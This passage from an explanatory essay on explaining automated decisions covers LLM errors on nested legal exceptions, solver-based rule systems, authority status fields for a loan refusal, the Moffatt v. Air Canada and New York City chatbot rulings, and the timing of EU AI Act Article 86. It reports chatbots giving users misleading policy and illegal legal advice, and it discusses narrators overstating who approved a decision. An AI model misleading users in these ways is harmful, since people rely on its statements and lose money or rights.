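The researchers' test would not detect this. They remove one part of the graph at a time, generate the text again and measure how much its meaning changes, which shows how strongly each part influenced the text. When they removed the publication from this example, the model still praised the researcher's "significant contributions" to financial auditing.

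### Leaving chains of exceptions to a solver

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models that had to work out the verdict themselves. They concentrated on rules with exceptions to exceptions, including an invented law about spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
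- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

Let *A* mean that the person has the hours and the licence, *B* that they are 60 or over, *C* that the mission is orbital, and *D* that they have 1,000 hours. They satisfy this part of the law if

$$A \lor (B \land \lnot C) \lor D$$

For a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, *A* and *B* are false but *D* is true, so the person qualifies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time.

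In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers ran each of the seven failed cases ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong, so the errors were not random. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful acceptances.

A month later, Opus, under the same model name, got 67 of the 68 cases right on the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues conclude that model behaviour can change without notice. The change in Opus is hard to attribute to chance after 70 consecutive failures, but Sonnet's two-case drop could easily be chance. This matters for any system that relies on a single test of its narrator, such as the admission test in *ABDA-NL*. A lender should repeat such tests regularly, even if the model's name stays the same.

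These models are several releases old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Some of them had reached 100% on the original insurance cases by April, and the four set-ups tested on 20 harder cases each got between 18 and 20 right. The better argument for a solver is that it applies the same rules the same way every time.

There are also other reasons to be cautious about the study. An earlier version reported that GPT-5.4 scored 7 out of 11 at low reasoning effort. The researchers later got 11 out of 11, found no saved script that reproduced the old figure, and withdrew the finding. In another version, their software had cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as wrong, which gave it a score of 27% instead of 64%. All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops the solver-based system.

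In that system, a language model reads the legislation and drafts rules in a restricted language. Code turns the rules into logical constraints, and a solver applies them to each person's data. The language model plays no part in applying the rules. The solver scored 100% on the researchers' own cases, but the researchers had defined the right answers by the same formal rules, so the score shows only that the solver follows its rules.

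A test on 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, is more informative. In this test, a language model had to extract the facts from text before the solver could apply the rules. The combined system answered 94.8% correctly, compared with 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. On the tasks the researchers picked at random, the difference was not statistically significant.

Each criterion in the system also carries a tag for the passage of law it came from, such as a paragraph of the British Nationality Act 1981. Code looks up the tag and attaches the section and a direct quotation. If the model gave no valid tag, the software searches for the most similar passage and can return a related but wrong clause. Ideally, the graph would record which method found the source, because a narrator that writes "under paragraph 1" makes a citation found by search sound as certain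 as one found by tag.

Simpson and colleagues guarantee only the last of three steps, in which the solver applies the rules. If the system misses part of the law or the model translates it wrongly, the solver will consistently apply the wrong rule. In their pilot in UK immigration work, solicitors still make the decisions, so an explanation that presented the solver's output as the decision would overstate its authority.

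A narrator shouldn't have to evaluate exceptions either. If a lender waives its 40% rule for some customers, the graph should record whether the waiver applied in this case.

### Recording who approved what

Moghaddam's proposed argument graphs allow a claim without evidence only as an assumption for a person to approve. Each AI-written node must include a history of the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits, so that an auditor could trace a sentence back to the model that drafted it and the reviewer who approved it. Evidence must come from an authorised type of source, and required steps, such as an identity check, must be present.

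The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment. Its published procedure saves a graph as soon as the automatic checks pass, without waiting for human approval. An assumption that still needs approval could enter the record correctly labeled but unreviewed. A graph therefore needs to record separately whether approval is required and whether anyone has given it.

Even a completed approval field may not show who actually makes the decision. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, gives the example of a company whose policy requires a regional director to approve discounts above 10%. The new director has the title, but the sales staff still take these requests to the previous one. Shariff proposes comparing formal authority with decision logs, correspondence and interviews, though nobody has yet tested the method. The same problem could arise at a lender whose loan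 officers confirm every refusal without reading the file. An explanation that said "A loan officer has reviewed this decision" would match the graph but mislead the applicant.

### Four status fields for a decision graph

Together, these designs suggest that a decision graph needs at least four fields about authority. In the loan example, they could look like this:

| Field | Value in the loan graph | Wording it supports | Wording it rules out |
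|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | N6: the lender's software | "Our software refused your application" | "Our credit team concluded" |
| Standing of the rule | N4: internal rule, which the lender can waive | "Our own lending rule" | "The law requires" |
| Finality | N6: provisional; a person will review it and can overturn it | "This refusal is provisional" | "Our decision is final" |
| Approver | N6: approval required, not yet given | "Nobody has reviewed this refusal yet" | "A manager has approved this refusal" |

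Templates can print these values, and code can compare them with a narrator's text, but both depend on how precisely the lender fills in the fields. A rule's standing includes both where it comes from and whether it has exceptions. A statute can allow exceptions, and an internal rule can be absolute, so "law" and "necessarily" need separate values.

"Final" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the lender won't look at the application again, or that the applicant has no further remedy anywhere. Recording who can still change the result, and how, avoids the ambiguity and gives the narrator something useful to write.

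The approver field should show what was approved and whether a person or a program approved it. A compliance officer who approved the letter's template, or a manager who approved the 40% rule, has not approved this refusal, but a narrator could easily describe either approval as "our staff approved this decision".

When a loan officer confirms the refusal, the software should add a new node that rests on N6, with its own decider and date, instead of overwriting N6. The lender can then check the first letter against the graph as it stood when the letter went out.

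### An airline's chatbot

Careful internal records don't help a customer who sees only the text. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

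Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund, so Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of these and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

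Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The chatbot had linked to a real and relevant page, but that page contradicted its answer. A lender that relies on citations for protection could face the same problem. If a narrator writes "send us new payslips within 90 days and we will reconsider", a link to the lender's actual policy may not undo the promise.

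Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't show that a language model caused the error. A person may have written the faulty answer in advance. The ruling also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms without supplying a copy of them. And because this was a small-claims ruling in one Canadian province, it doesn't determine how courts elsewhere would treat a similar case.

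### A city's chatbot and the limits of single cases

New York City's chatbot for business owners used a language model. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city.

This case differs from Moffatt's because the city's chatbot misstated the law. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy, and the tribunal could make the airline bear the cost. A chatbot's mistake cannot change the law, so an employer who followed the city's advice would still have broken it, and the workers would have lost their tips. Such advice is also more believable on an official website, because readers expect a city to know its own rules.

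Neither case shows how often chatbots make such errors. A wrong answer leads to a published ruling only if someone relies on it, loses money, keeps a record, complains, fails to get a settlement and takes the case further. A single ruling would suggest about 1,000 wrong answers if one in 1,000 ended this way, but about 100,000 if only one in 100,000 did. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct answers, which the ruling doesn't give.

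Journalists have good reason to ask questions that are likely to expose mistakes, so their tests don't estimate a typical error rate. Demonstrations usually have the opposite bias, because developers choose examples that work. To learn how often its narrator overstates authority, a lender would have to check a random sample of the letters it has sent, including those nobody complained about.

### What Article 86 requires, and from when

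In the European Union, some people have a right to an explanation whether or not anyone has misled them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the European Commission's text of this right as of 27 July 2026. The right applies when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

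That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions under EU and national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Credit scoring is one of the uses in Annex III, but the lender in the loan example might fall outside the article. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and the example has just one such rule. A lender that used a statistical model to score applicants would have a much weaker case for exemption.

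Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence an individual decision. A narrator that writes to the applicant after the decision presumably has no such influence. But if a loan officer reads the narrator's account before confirming the refusal, the narrator may count as part of the high-risk system.

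It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. These include Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and main duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III.

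Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that no such system legally exists until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the amendment postponed the lender's other duties but not the right to an explanation. Neither Article 86 nor Article 113 settles the question, so a cautious lender would answer requests for explanations now.

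The article does not prescribe any particular wording. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, an applicant needs to know who decided, whether the rule can be waived and who can still change the result, as well as the figures. With the status fields filled in, a template could produce this answer for the refused applicant:

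> Our software compared your monthly debt payments of 1,080 (N2) with your monthly income of 2,400 (N1) and calculated a ratio of 45% (N3). It refused your application under our own lending rule, which sets a limit of 40% and which we can waive (N4). Nobody has reviewed this refusal yet. A person will review it and can overturn it (N6).
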